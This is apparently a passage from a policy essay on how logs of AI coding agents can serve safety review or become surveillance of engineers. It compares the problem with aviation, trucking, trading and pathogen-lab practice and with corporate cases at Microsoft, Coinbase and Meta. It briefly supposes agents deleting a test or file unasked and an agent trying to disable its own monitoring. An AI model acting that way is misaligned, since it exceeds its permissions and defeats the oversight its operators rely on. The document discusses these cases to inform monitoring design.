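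An older API gave only totals, and only for teams or organisations with at least five licensed members on the day in question. GitHub closed it on 2 April 2026, according to *REST API endpoints for Copilot metrics*. GitHub also had two APIs with data on single users, which it closed a month earlier, according to *Closing down notice of legacy Copilot metrics APIs* (2026). The replacement offers much more detail about each person than those two did.

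GitHub kept a minimum group size of five for a team report that it added in May 2026, so the report shows combined figures only for teams of at least five people. However, GitHub's *Team-level Copilot usage metrics now available via API* (2026) notes that members of smaller teams remain visible in the individual report. A minimum group size therefore doesn't protect anyone from a reader who already has the individual figures. If Brandt's team has four people, for example, an administrator can't get a ready-made team report but can look up all four by name.

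In June 2026 GitHub added to its Copilot usage metrics API the number of AI credits, its billing units, that each user consumes per day. GitHub's *AI credits consumed per user now in the Copilot usage metrics API* (2026) recommends using this figure to plan budgets and see where Copilot is most valuable. GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026) suggests using individual figures to find teams that need training or better documentation. These are ordinary aims for a company, though team totals would often be enough.

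GitHub lets the owners of the company's account, billing managers and anyone whose role includes permission view these figures. Brandt's line manager doesn't get access automatically, but an owner can give them such a role or send them the file.

Until July 2026, a safety reviewer could learn little from the usage reports about why an agent had failed. That month GitHub began a public preview that lets some large customers collect prompts, responses and records of the agent's tool use from all versions of Copilot. According to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026), customers have to turn this on. They can then stream the data continuously to their security software or fetch the last 48 hours of it. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* shows that each streamed record includes the text of the request or response and a number identifying the user. A reviewer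 can now see the deleted test, but anyone else with access to the records can also read Brandt's prompts.

GitHub has also changed how long it keeps data. In February 2025 it began clearing the date of a user's last activity after 90 days instead of keeping it indefinitely (GitHub, *Updating retention period for last_activity_at values on the Copilot user management API*, 2025). The software company Hyrax reported that from 28 September 2026 GitHub would keep Copilot Chat data for the life of the account instead of 28 days, unless the customer opted out (*Two GitHub Copilot Defaults Your Legal Team Hasn't Seen*, 2026).

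As of September 2026, GitHub also sorts users into four groups by how they use Copilot: passive, code first, agent first and multi-agent. Using a feature on two days out of 28 can be enough to move a user into a higher group. An engineer who asks Copilot questions every day but writes all their own code may still count as passive.

GitHub then compares how many pull requests the groups merge. If passive users average 10 a month and everyone else averages 20, the dashboard shows a "2x multiplier". It can't show that Copilot caused the difference, because people who merge a lot of code may also be keener on new tools, and some passive users may write little code. The dashboard also compares the cost of Copilot with an assumed level of developer pay. GitHub offers these figures for judging whether Copilot is worth the money, but a manager could easily read "passive" as a judgement on the engineer.

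Tools can report on agents without breaking the figures down by person. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) added daily counts of the pull requests that Copilot's agent created and the number of those that the team merged, for each repository (a store of code for one project). These counts can show that an agent does badly on one project, although they still identify a person if only one engineer works on it.

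The table gives the defaults for the four main sources of data.

| Data | Default | Identifies the engineer? | Includes instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code export | Off (25 November 2026) | Yes, by email if signed in with a Claude account | Only their length, unless turned on |
| Cowork export | Off (2026) | Yes, by email | Depends on a separate setting |
| Copilot usage reports | Off (October 2025; customers still had to enable them in July 2026) | Yes, in the individual figures | No |
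| Copilot session streaming | Off (2 July 2026, in preview) | Yes, by user number | Yes |

### Recording both the person and the agent

These logs contain engineers' names because engineers sign in and the agent works with their permissions. Claude Code has no account of its own in a session that a developer starts, so Anthropic attributes its commands and edits to that developer. If the customer reaches the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, there is no Claude account to record, so Claude Code exports a random identifier for the installation and the customer has to add names itself. GitHub's audit log has one field that marks an action as an agent's and another for the person who initiated it. Administrators can also filter the list of agent sessions by that person.

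Other systems need to know who is acting too. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for someone without having their password. The program instead presents a token, a digital pass with limited rights. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard known as RFC 8693, describe two ways for one party to act for another. In impersonation, the agent's token makes it indistinguishable from Brandt. In delegation, the token identifies both Brandt, the "subject" whose authority the agent is using, and the agent, the "actor". The relevant part of a delegation token might look like this:

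```
"sub": "t.brandt",
"act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
```

If the first agent hands part of the job to a second, the token can list both. The system that receives the token must decide on access based only on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors stay in the token as a record of who passed the task to whom.

Brandt has good reason to prefer delegation. With impersonation, a server's log would show Brandt deleting a file that the agent had deleted without being asked. The log would also be less useful to the safety reviewer, because nothing in it would indicate that an agent was involved.

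Leaving the person out of the log causes a different problem. Suppose only the engineers who maintain a company's payment system may authorise an agent to change it, and an agent makes a change. If the log identifies only the agent, an auditor can see what changed but can't check whether one of those engineers authorised it. A similar problem can arise with Claude Tag, which lets staff call on Claude in a Slack channel. Claude works there under an identity shared by the whole organisation. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user fields to find out who made a request, though the channel's history would presumably show that.

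The auditor needs to connect the action to someone's authority, but doesn't necessarily need a name. If the log and the list of authorised engineers both use the code D-4827, the auditor can confirm that D-4827 was allowed to approve the change. Nobody needs to look up who D-4827 is unless the code isn't on the list. Jones and colleagues recommend putting as little data as possible in a token, which may mean identifying the user by a pseudonym.

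Links to other records can undo this protection. When Copilot's agent saves a change to the code, it lists the person who started the task as co-author. Since March 2026 it has also added a permanent link to the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). A reviewer who finds a strange line of code can use the link to see why the agent wrote it. But if the company had replaced Brandt's name with D-4827 in the log, anyone who could open both the log and the record of the change could work out that D-4827 was Brandt.

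Products still record delegation in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format for identifying the person who gave authority and the agent that used it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) includes options for disclosing all or only part of a chain of agents. Both are draft proposals that companies don't have to follow.

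### What a network gateway misses

A company can also try to record agents' requests as they leave its network with a gateway, a program that logs requests and forwards them to AI models. In the 93-day trial of their logging tool, the Agent Token Manager, Hou and colleagues compared a gateway's records with transcripts, the session files that coding agents save on the engineer's machine. Of the 6,775 requests in the transcripts, the gateway had recorded 91, or 1.3%.

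The other 6,684 came from agents signed in through a subscription, which didn't use the gateway. The trial was small, and the share would be very different at a company that required everyone to use its gateway. Still, a company that relies on a gateway should check how much agent activity the gateway records.

A company that wants a more complete record of its agents may have to read their transcripts, which are more private because they contain the engineer's prompts, source code and possibly passwords. The Agent Token Manager limits the intrusion by reading transcripts on the engineer's machine and not sending prompts to an outside collector.

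Transcripts can also be wrong about which model the agent used. In a separate test of 60 requests, the transcripts listed Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the gateway had sent every request to MiniMax-M2.7. A reviewer who read only the transcripts would have blamed the wrong model for any mistakes. Comparing the transcripts with the gateway's records fixes this and doesn't require knowing who the engineer was. Hou and colleagues matched records by time, model and number of tokens, but hadn't measured how often this produced false matches.

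Hou and colleagues propose a standard record with five parts: identity and session, the task, the choice of model, the details of each request, and the outcome. The developer appears as a hash, such as "a3f2b9c1d8e0", which is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who has the staff list and knows the method can still identify the developer by hashing every name and looking for a match. For 2,000 employees, this would take an ordinary computer well under a second. Adding a secret key to the calculation would stop people who don't have the key, but Hou and colleagues don't specify one.

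Claude Code doesn't export a hash of a company's settings by default, because someone could work out short settings by hashing guesses and comparing them with the exported hash. Anthropic takes this precaution even though the settings aren't data about people.

The hash also complicates the coaching that Hou and colleagues propose. They point out that two engineers may produce the same number of accepted changes while one consistently uses five times as many tokens. The log might show that the heavier user gives the agent too much material, skips planning or keeps retrying without adding information. But for the advice to reach that engineer, either someone has to match the hash to a name, or the software has to show the advice only to that engineer.

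A manager who used these data to coach engineers would be monitoring developers. The figures are easy to misread, since an engineer who uses five times as many tokens as a colleague may be fixing harder bugs. Hou and colleagues hypothesize that coaching helps, but their trial didn't test this. They also warn that the data could be misused and propose safeguards, including a ban on using them to rank engineers.

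### Which fields serve which purpose

The fields these tools record can be sorted by what a company needs them for:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Needed to judge the agent | Commands and edits; errors and test results; the agent's final message; model and software version; which subagent acted |
| Needed only to judge the person | Readable name or email address; time at the keyboard; prompts, sessions and credits per person; Copilot usage group |
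| Useful for both | Instructions; a code standing for the person; exact times; approvals and rejections; retries, tokens and cost; whether the team accepted the code |

The second row has exceptions. An administrator may need a name to cancel an unused licence, an investigator may need one after a serious incident, and credits per person can help with budgets. None of these uses requires giving a manager a daily table of named engineers.

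Most of the difficulty lies in the last row. A reviewer often needs the instructions and approvals, and retries and cost help compare AI models. Claude Code also exports its version and numbers the events in order, which reduces the need for exact times. But Hou and colleagues needed times to match the gateway's records with the transcripts, so a company can't always do without them.

Removing the fields in the second row achieves little if those in the last row still come with a name, because most of the second row is totals per person. If GitHub stopped reporting how many prompts each engineer sends, a customer with the session stream could still count them by user number. The customer could also work out when Brandt starts and stops, which GitHub's daily reports don't show.

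## What aviation, trucking, trading and pathogen research show

Like AI companies, other industries keep records that describe both a machine and the person operating it. An airline's data on a hard landing also describe how the pilot flew, and a record of a truck's driving time also shows how long its driver drove. Many airlines and pilots' unions agreed to keep monitoring of the aircraft separate from monitoring of the pilot, while many trucking companies combined the two. Financial regulators openly ask whether a person or an algorithm was responsible for a trade. In pathogen research, the debate was about how closely the US government should vet scientists who could steal a deadly microbe.

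### Flight data monitoring and the gatekeeper

Investigators read an airliner's crash-proof flight recorder after an accident. Many airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights, to find dangerous habits and procedures before anyone gets hurt. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), describes how such a programme typically works:

1. A recorder on the aircraft stores its speed, altitude, engine power and other measurements, mostly once a second. Some recorders store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement. Maintenance staff collect the data every 3 to 20 days, unless the aircraft sends them wirelessly.
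2. Software on the ground compares the data with limits that the airline has set. For example, it might flag every flight that banked at more than 45 degrees.
3. During this first processing, the software hides any details that could identify the crew. An analyst checks whether the event really happened or a sensor was faulty.
4. A team of airline staff and pilots' representatives reviews the events. If it needs to know why a crew did something, it goes to the gatekeeper, who can look up which crew was flying. The gatekeeper is normally a working captain chosen by the pilots' union. Nobody may approach the crew unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper usually makes the call.
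5. In the FAA's model plan, the airline permanently removes the identifying details after seven days. From then on, nobody can trace the crew.

Suppose the software flags a bank of 60 degrees. The gatekeeper calls the captain, who explains that the crew turned sharply to avoid another aircraft. The team learns the cause without the captain's manager finding out who was flying.

According to the FAA, data combined from many flights have proved more useful than detailed data from one flight for finding the root causes of recurring problems. If every type of aircraft descends too fast at one airport, the cause may be the way air traffic controllers direct planes there. If only one type does, the airline might look at that aircraft or at how it trains the crews who fly it.

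The FAA's model plan also contains a promise from senior management never to discipline a pilot because of these data. An airline that keeps the promise examines how its crews fly, but no pilot's job depends on the results. The same arrangement at an AI company would count as system monitoring.

Pilots also needed protection from the regulator, which can fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) records that airlines and pilots' associations supported the programmes but said they would stop taking part unless the FAA legally limited its use of the data. The FAA first offered to give up only "punitive" uses and keep "remedial" ones. Most commenters objected, pointing out that Congress had asked for broader protection, and the FAA largely gave way. Under the final rule (14 CFR 13.401), the FAA will not use data from these programmes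 in enforcement action against an airline or its employees.

The protection has limits:

- It doesn't cover criminal or deliberate acts.
- It covers only programmes that the FAA has approved. To keep that approval, an airline must give the FAA combined data, tell it about corrective action, and fix the problems that the data reveal.
- It doesn't cover evidence from other sources. The FAA expected to use the combined data to decide where to send its inspectors, and it can act on whatever they see.

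Section 13.401 restricts only the FAA's use of recorder data, although AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes federal law as also forbidding airlines from using the data for discipline. The limits on airlines come from company policy and agreements with their pilots, so a pilot without a union is protected only by company policy.

The number of accidents that flight data monitoring has prevented is hard to estimate. The FAA reports that airlines with such programmes agree that they have avoided serious incidents and accidents, but it also says that putting a value on prevented accidents is almost impossible. The airlines are not neutral judges, but they pay to take part, and by 2004 some had run their programmes for more than 20 years. According to the FAA, the programmes were still voluntary in the United States in 2026.

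### Electronic logs in trucks

US law limits how long truck drivers may work, because tired drivers are dangerous. For decades drivers wrote their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. As Levinson points out in *‘Data Driven’ Review*, truckers, their employers and their customers have all evaded the limits when it was profitable. An electronic logging device makes this harder by connecting to the engine and automatically recording when the truck is running and roughly where it is.

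In 2010 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, decided that a company would have to fit the devices in all its trucks for two years if a single review found that it had broken the rules on hours more than 10% of the time. The requirement would also cover the company's drivers who had never broken a rule. Three drivers and a drivers' association challenged the decision in court.

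The law at the time required any such regulation to ensure that the devices were "not used to harass vehicle operators", though it let companies use them to monitor productivity. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (Wood, 2011), a federal appeals court struck down the rule because the agency had not explained how it would prevent harassment. The word "harass" appeared only once in everything the agency had published with the rule. The agency's lawyer told the court that companies would use the devices only to monitor productivity, but the agency had written that they were for monitoring safety and *not* productivity.

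Wood thought the agency should have distinguished productivity monitoring from harassment and examined how often drivers were harassed at companies that already had the devices. Drivers had complained that employers who could see their remaining hours in real time pressed them to keep driving when tired. The agency replied that it had studied privacy, but Wood held that privacy and harassment are different. An employer can keep a driver's data confidential and still use it to bully the driver.

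In 2012, Congress told the government to require the devices in most trucks that cross state lines and to consider drivers' privacy and the risk of harassment, according to Justia's *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016). The agency's new rule, issued in 2015, defined harassment narrowly. A company harasses a driver if it uses information from the device to do something that it knows, or should know, will make the driver exceed the limits or drive while ill or tired. Ranking drivers by delivery speed is not harassment under this rule unless it has that result. The same court upheld the rule in 2016 and found its protection against harassment sufficient, according to McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Denies Challenge to FMCSA Electronic Logging Device Rule* (2016).

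In *Data Driven*, the sociologist Karen Levy describes what companies did with the technology, based on several years of interviewing drivers at truck stops and trade shows and visiting trucking firms. Many firms had already bought fleet-management systems that recorded fuel use, hard braking, speed and location as well as hours. Dispatchers had once depended on drivers to tell them what was happening on the road. Now they could contradict a driver who said it was time to stop by pointing to the hours left on the screen. Some firms also pressured drivers by showing their scores to colleagues and even involving their families.

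The government required logging devices in trucks for safety, and employers added uses it had not asked for, such as performance tracking. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* compares the mandate to a law requiring everyone to carry a device that makes phone calls. Nearly everyone would end up with a smartphone, including its camera and location tracking, because that is what shops sell. Similarly, trucking companies that had to buy a logging device could easily get performance tracking in the same package.

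Levy told Truckers News (*New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*) that drivers found the distrust implied by the devices very hard to accept. Many thought the industry's real problems were low pay and "detention time", the hours they spend waiting at warehouses, often unpaid. Recording those hours on a logging device doesn't get drivers paid for them.

### Fewer hours violations, more speeding

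The mandate took effect on 18 December 2017. The government had estimated that it would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether the mandate made the roads safer. It compared small trucking companies, most of which had waited until the law forced them to install the devices, with eight large companies that had installed them years earlier. Since the mandate changed little for the large companies, any change found only in the small ones was probably due to the mandate.

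The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports figures from four million roadside inspections and all federally reportable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. After the mandate, companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the limits on hours, but 26% more for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes at small companies did not fall compared with those at large ones, and may have risen.

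Scott and colleagues explain this with offence displacement, the idea from criminology that people may switch to another kind of offence when the authorities watch one kind more closely. Many truckers earn more by covering more miles. A driver who can no longer work a secret extra hour can make up some of the distance by driving faster, which the official log doesn't record.

The finding on hours is stronger than the finding on crashes, because the data end less than nine months after the mandate began and serious crashes are rare enough that their number could change by chance. The Trucker reported that an earlier version of the study found a 9% rise in crashes for companies with two to 20 trucks, but the published article is more cautious. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government could not confirm that the mandate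 had improved safety.

In the study, the state became able to enforce one rule much more strictly on drivers at one-truck companies. The owner of such a company is often its only driver, with no manager to read the log, so the study does not show what happens when employers rank their drivers. An AI company that judged engineers by how often they had to repeat a request to a coding agent should expect something similar, with engineers accepting worse code to avoid asking again.

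### Codes for traders and algorithms

Financial regulators want to know who was involved in a trade, because a trader can make a great deal of money by breaking the rules. Since January 2018, EU investment firms have had to report their transactions in shares, bonds and similar products to a regulator by the end of the next working day. One field in the report shows who or what within the firm made the investment decision, and another shows who or what decided how to carry it out. In each field, the firm enters either a code for a person, based on something like a passport or national identity number, or a code for an algorithm.

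A trader at a bank might decide to buy 50,000 shares with the bank's money and have an algorithm split the order and time each purchase. The bank's report to the regulator then names the trader as responsible for the decision and the algorithm as responsible for the execution. If several people or algorithms had a part in either, the bank must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it fixed in advance. The bank gives each algorithm its own code and must keep using that code, so a regulator can follow an algorithm's behaviour over months as easily as a trader's.

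Keeping the codes for traders and algorithms separate helps both kinds of monitoring. A regulator who sees a suspicious pattern can tell whether to start with a person or a piece of software, and a trader isn't automatically blamed for what an algorithm did. Delegation tokens allow the same distinction for coding agents by identifying both the engineer and the agent. To limit who learns a trader's identity, firms commonly replace the personal code with a short number in the orders they send to exchanges and supply the key separately.

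In the United States, FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates brokerage firms, licenses the people who design trading algorithms, since the code doesn't show who they are. Since January 2017, people at these firms have had to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy for trading shares and some related products, or if they supervise that work day to day. They have to pass an exam and disclose any criminal or disciplinary history, and FINRA can fine them or bar them from the industry. An engineer who only writes code to a lead developer's instructions doesn't need to register.

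FINRA reasoned that badly designed algorithms had broken market rules, and that designers who knew the rules would make fewer such mistakes. Registration makes a few senior people answerable for an algorithm without recording how they spend the day. It openly targets individuals, who know before they take the job that they will have to register.

Even in trading, regulators don't always pursue the person who made the mistake. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, when faulty software sent over four million orders to the market while processing 212. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US markets regulator, fined the firm $12 million. It criticised Knight for not having a second technician check the installation, and didn't name the technician who made the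 mistake.

### The 2009 advice on vetting scientists

In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to US politicians and journalists. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. Investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. If the investigators were right, the attacker was someone the government relied on to protect the country from anthrax.

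By then the government had already tightened access to "select agents", its term for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anyone who wanted to work with them unescorted had to pass a security risk assessment. Applicants gave their fingerprints and answered questions about crimes, drug use and mental illness. Officials then searched federal databases for a criminal record or links to terrorism. The FBI would get an automatic alert if an approved scientist was later arrested.

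After the accusation against Ivins, the government asked its biosecurity advisory board whether to go further. One option was a national "personnel reliability program" like those for people who handle nuclear weapons, which can include psychological tests, lie detectors, credit checks, drug tests and continuing observation by supervisors. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the board's report, recommended against it for several reasons:

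- Existing controls were already much stricter than in 2001, and laboratories screened people before applying for them. Fewer than 1% of applicants had failed the federal assessment.
- There was little evidence that the extra tests could identify a future attacker. Psychological tests often detect serious mental illness, but the board thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to detect a wish to do harm. Credit checks would reveal little, since many honest graduate students are in debt.
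- Burdensome checks could drive talented young scientists into other fields and move research abroad, which would leave the country less able to develop vaccines. They might also isolate the scientists who remained and so make an insider attack *more* likely.
- Most of these pathogens occur in nature, and a thief can grow a large amount from a tiny sample. Even perfect security inside laboratories would therefore remove only part of the danger.

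Instead, the board proposed closing gaps in the existing assessment, checking references properly, and shortening the list of pathogens or grading it by risk. It also wanted laboratory leaders to know their staff well, and colleagues to report worrying behaviour without feeling that they were "snitching". Individual laboratories could still set up stricter programmes.

The board examined the evidence for testing more critically than the evidence for its own proposals. It recommended engaged leadership largely because the people it consulted kept mentioning it. A failure rate below 1% among applicants does not show that screening works, since the rate would be just as low if hardly any applicants had a criminal record and the dangerous ones passed. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) noted that people accused or convicted in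 several major US espionage and terrorism cases had passed their screening, so it also considered how to monitor staff after they were cleared.

The board also had received no briefing on what the anthrax investigation had found about vetting. In 2011 a court-authorized panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, reported that Ivins's medical records contained enough to bar him from working with anthrax, if anyone responsible had looked. That is a serious argument for closer vetting, but the panel already knew whom it was looking for. It could not say how many harmless scientists with similar records the same test would have excluded.

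The government eventually chose something between the board's advice and a full national programme. In July 2010 President Obama ordered officials to grade the list of pathogens by risk, and new rules in October 2012 placed the most dangerous, including anthrax and Ebola, in a top tier. Laboratories that hold these must assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, and keep doing so afterwards. They must also have procedures for staff to report concerns about themselves and each other. The rules leave much of the method to the laboratory and don't require lie detector tests. For everyone with access to a listed pathogen, in any tier, the federal assessment now lasts three years instead of five.

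### What carries over to AI companies

Airlines protected pilots by controlling who could connect a flight to its crew, and for how long, rather than by collecting less information. An AI company could do the same by appointing a gatekeeper for its logs, but it would have more trouble hiding who was involved. Flight data consist of speeds and angles, and thousands of flights look alike, but the wording and file names in a coding agent's log can identify the engineer even without a name.

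The pilots also had bargaining power because their unions could refuse to take part, and the airlines and the FAA would then have lost data they badly wanted. Few AI engineers in the United States belong to a union. The best of them have some influence over their pay because they can threaten to leave for a rival, but a single engineer has little chance of negotiating rules for a company's logs or checking whether managers follow them. A German works council could do both, and could appoint a gatekeeper the staff trust.

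Crashes are too rare for airlines to learn enough from them, so airlines also need data on small errors in ordinary flights, which requires pilots' cooperation. Coding agents fail often, and the company that builds them can provoke failures in tests without any engineer present. To find common faults, it therefore needs its employees' logs less than an airline needs its pilots' data. The comparison with aviation fits rare, dangerous behaviour better. If an agent tries to disable its own monitoring once in a million sessions, tests may never show it, and the company will depend on records of real work and on engineers willing to explain what happened.

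Pilots do not build their aircraft, however, so an airline can report a faulty flap to its mechanics without casting doubt on the crew. At an AI company, an engineer whose session went wrong, such as Brandt, may also have helped train the agent. A finding about the agent can then reflect on Brandt's work, even if the reviewer ignores Brandt's instructions.

Trucking is a warning to legislators who want companies to log their AI agents. If a safety law makes a company install the equipment but doesn't limit its other uses, managers will find other uses for it. A rule that restricts only the regulator's use of the data, as section 13.401 does, isn't enough unless something else restrains the employer. If lawmakers do forbid misuse, Wood's ruling suggests they should define it, since the agency could not say what would count as harassment even when a court asked.

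The trading industry's approach could be applied to the few people who make the most consequential AI decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. An AI company could record who approved each decision and which agents carried it out, and a regulator could license the people in charge. For now, though, a licence would show little more than that its holder had taken a course, because AI safety has no settled rules comparable to the decades-old trading rules on which FINRA can examine algorithm designers.

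AI companies can in some ways rely less on vetting their staff than pathogen laboratories can. Anthrax is found in soil and can be grown from a small sample, whereas a model's weights don't occur in nature, and a thief who copies a thousandth of them can't reproduce the rest. Limits on copying therefore protect a model better than locks protect against anthrax, which reduces the need to judge people's characters. Ideas about how to train models are more like microbes, because a small leak can be enough and rivals may discover the same ideas on their own. The board's doubts about psychological tests and credit checks apply to AI companies too, since they are no better than laboratories at recognising someone who intends to do harm.

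## How company programmes came to track their own engineers

In trucking, employers added performance tracking to devices that a safety law had made them install. Software companies don't need such a law, because their staff work on computers that can record almost everything they do. Three cases since 2020 show how a company can end up with records of individual employees from data it first wanted for another purpose: an office-software feature from Microsoft, the ranking of staff by how much they use AI, and a Meta programme that recorded employees to train AI models. None began as a safety programme, so they are only indirect evidence of what could happen to the logs of coding agents.

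### Names in Microsoft's Productivity Score

In autumn 2020 Microsoft added Productivity Score to Microsoft 365, its package of office software. Each customer could earn up to 800 points, 100 in each of eight categories. Three categories covered technology, such as the quality of network connections. The other five covered habits, such as whether staff worked together in shared documents or emailed copies. Microsoft wanted customers to see whether they were making full use of the software they paid for. Jared Spataro, the vice-president in charge, wrote at the time that Productivity Score was not a tool for monitoring work.

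But administrators could also open a list of named employees that showed on how many of the past 28 days each person had done things like send email or use the chat. The names appeared unless the customer chose to hide them. In late November the Austrian privacy researcher Wolfie Christl drew attention to the list and called the feature a "full-fledged workplace surveillance tool". Microsoft told the Guardian that it provided figures for individuals so that administrators could offer technical help.

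About a week later, on 1 December, Spataro announced that Microsoft would remove the names. The five categories on habits would show only totals for the whole organisation. The technical categories would still identify devices, because an administrator needs to know which laptop to repair. Microsoft renamed the feature Adoption Score in 2022.

Microsoft could agree so quickly to remove names because the score had never depended on them. A company needs only a total to see that few of its staff share documents. Microsoft 365 already recorded activity by account, so leaving the names in was probably less work than taking them out.

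Microsoft's change applied only to Productivity Score. The ordinary usage reports in Microsoft 365 kept showing administrators what named people did until September 2021, when Microsoft began hiding the names by default. A senior administrator can still choose to show them. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, left a similar gap in its Copilot reports on small teams.

The case shows that a supplier can give a great many employers a list of named staff that most of them never requested, and that public criticism can get the names removed. No employer is publicly known to have used the list to judge anyone. The list covered office workers of every kind, and the software was not an AI system.

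### Ranking staff by their use of AI

A company that pays for coding agents wants to know how much they cost and whether its staff use them. The tools' usage reports can show both, often for each named user. In 2025 and 2026 several companies began to treat this data as a sign of how good their employees were.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, took the most drastic action based on the least data. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025 that after the company bought licences for the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor, colleagues warned him it would take months to get even half the engineers to use them. He ordered every engineer to sign up by the end of the week and called those who hadn't to a meeting on Saturday. Some had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, and he fired the rest. He later conceded that some people had disliked his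 heavy-handed approach.

Coinbase could find these engineers from just a list of people who had not activated their licences. Administrators normally use such a list to save money by cancelling unneeded licences. The list contained no prompts, working times or measure of anyone's code, but it was enough to start a process that ended in dismissals.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture had begun recording how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools each week. The firm had told them that promotion to leadership roles would require "regular adoption" of AI. Accenture replied that it needed the latest tools to serve its clients well. The policy did not apply to staff in 12 European countries, possibly because the laws there are stricter.

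Other companies put AI use into their appraisals without saying publicly how they would measure it:

- Shopify, which makes software for online shops, announced in April 2025 that it would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, argued that using AI well is a skill that people learn by using it a lot.
- At Microsoft, Julia Liuson, who ran the division that makes tools for programmers, told managers in June 2025 to consider AI use when they assessed their staff. Business Insider, which obtained the message, reported that some teams were considering a formal measure for the following year.
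- Meta told employees in November 2025 that it would assess them on their "AI-driven impact" from 2026, also according to Business Insider. Meta replied that it was well known that AI was a priority and that it wanted AI to help employees with their daily work. In April 2026 Ars Technica wrote that Meta had reportedly set goals for AI use for some staff, including engineers.

Leaderboards have also appeared inside AI companies. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that staff at Meta and OpenAI could compare their token use. The next month The Information described "Claudeonomics", a Meta leaderboard that an employee had built from the company's usage data. It gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend" and disappeared within days of the report. Nobody in management seems to have ordered it, and some of the people ranked probably enjoyed it. But after that, any manager at Meta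 who wanted to compare engineers by their AI use knew that the figures existed and were easy to rank.

A company may reasonably expect its engineers to learn a new tool, just as it expects them to learn a new programming language. But login and token counts measure how much engineers use AI, and hardly measure how well they use it. When Brandt's agent fails three times to fix a test, the same work raises Brandt's rank on a leaderboard of token use and lowers it on a chart of failed attempts.

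These cases are the best public evidence that data about AI tools can affect engineers' careers, but the evidence is limited. Apart from Armstrong's account and Lütke's announcement, most of what is known comes from leaked messages, which describe what managers should consider but not how much the data affected anyone's rating. The data also all came from systems for measuring adoption or cost. None of these companies is reported to have used a log kept for finding faults in agents to assess its engineers.

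### What Meta's Model Capability Initiative recorded

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers for a programme called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). According to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and occasionally took screenshots. Meta wanted to build agents that could operate ordinary office software. Its models were still poor at simple tasks such as choosing from a dropdown menu, so it wanted to train them on examples of people doing these tasks.

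MCI therefore began as a way to collect training data, not to oversee AI systems, and Meta did not present it as a way to oversee staff. A spokesman, Andy Stone, promised that Meta would use the data only to train models, and not to assess performance. He also said that there were safeguards for "sensitive content", but did not say what kinds of data they would exclude.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained at a staff meeting why the company preferred to record its own employees clicking on menus rather than hire contractors to do it. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes leaked audio of the meeting, in which he said that models learn from watching "really smart people" and that Meta's staff were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire.

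MCI fits neither of the two kinds of monitoring. It recorded people more than AI systems, so it was not system monitoring, and if Meta kept its promise not to judge those people, it was not developer monitoring either. Its data would still have been close to ideal for a manager who wanted to judge them. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also planned to record how staff supervised agents, so that the agents could "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and improve. A record of when engineers stepped in would help to correct the agents, but it would also show which engineers stepped in too late.

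Staff questioned Bosworth about the programme on Meta's internal forums, and Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes several of his answers. He told an employee who asked about opting out that this was impossible on a company laptop. He advised people worried about the software recording Gmail not to read personal email at work. When asked whether Meta had reviewed the programme for privacy, he said it had completed "the usual kind" of review. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, and some employees feared that they were training their replacements.

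Over the following weeks they learned that the software collected more than they had understood. Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, reports, based on internal documents, that the software drew on more than 200 apps and websites and captured emails and messages that colleagues abroad sent to US employees. Meta had said that the programme would affect only US employees. Another Meta spokesman, Dave Arnold, replied that the company had installed the tool only on US devices and had told the colleagues abroad about it. He said that Meta was interested in how people used computers, not in what was on their screens.

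Meta told staff that it would keep the data "dissociated" from information that identified them, and so could not look up or delete any one person's records. This makes it harder for a manager to search for an engineer by name, but it also means an engineer who objects can't have the records removed. The separation can't be complete if the records contain whole emails and chats, because people sign their messages and address each other by name.

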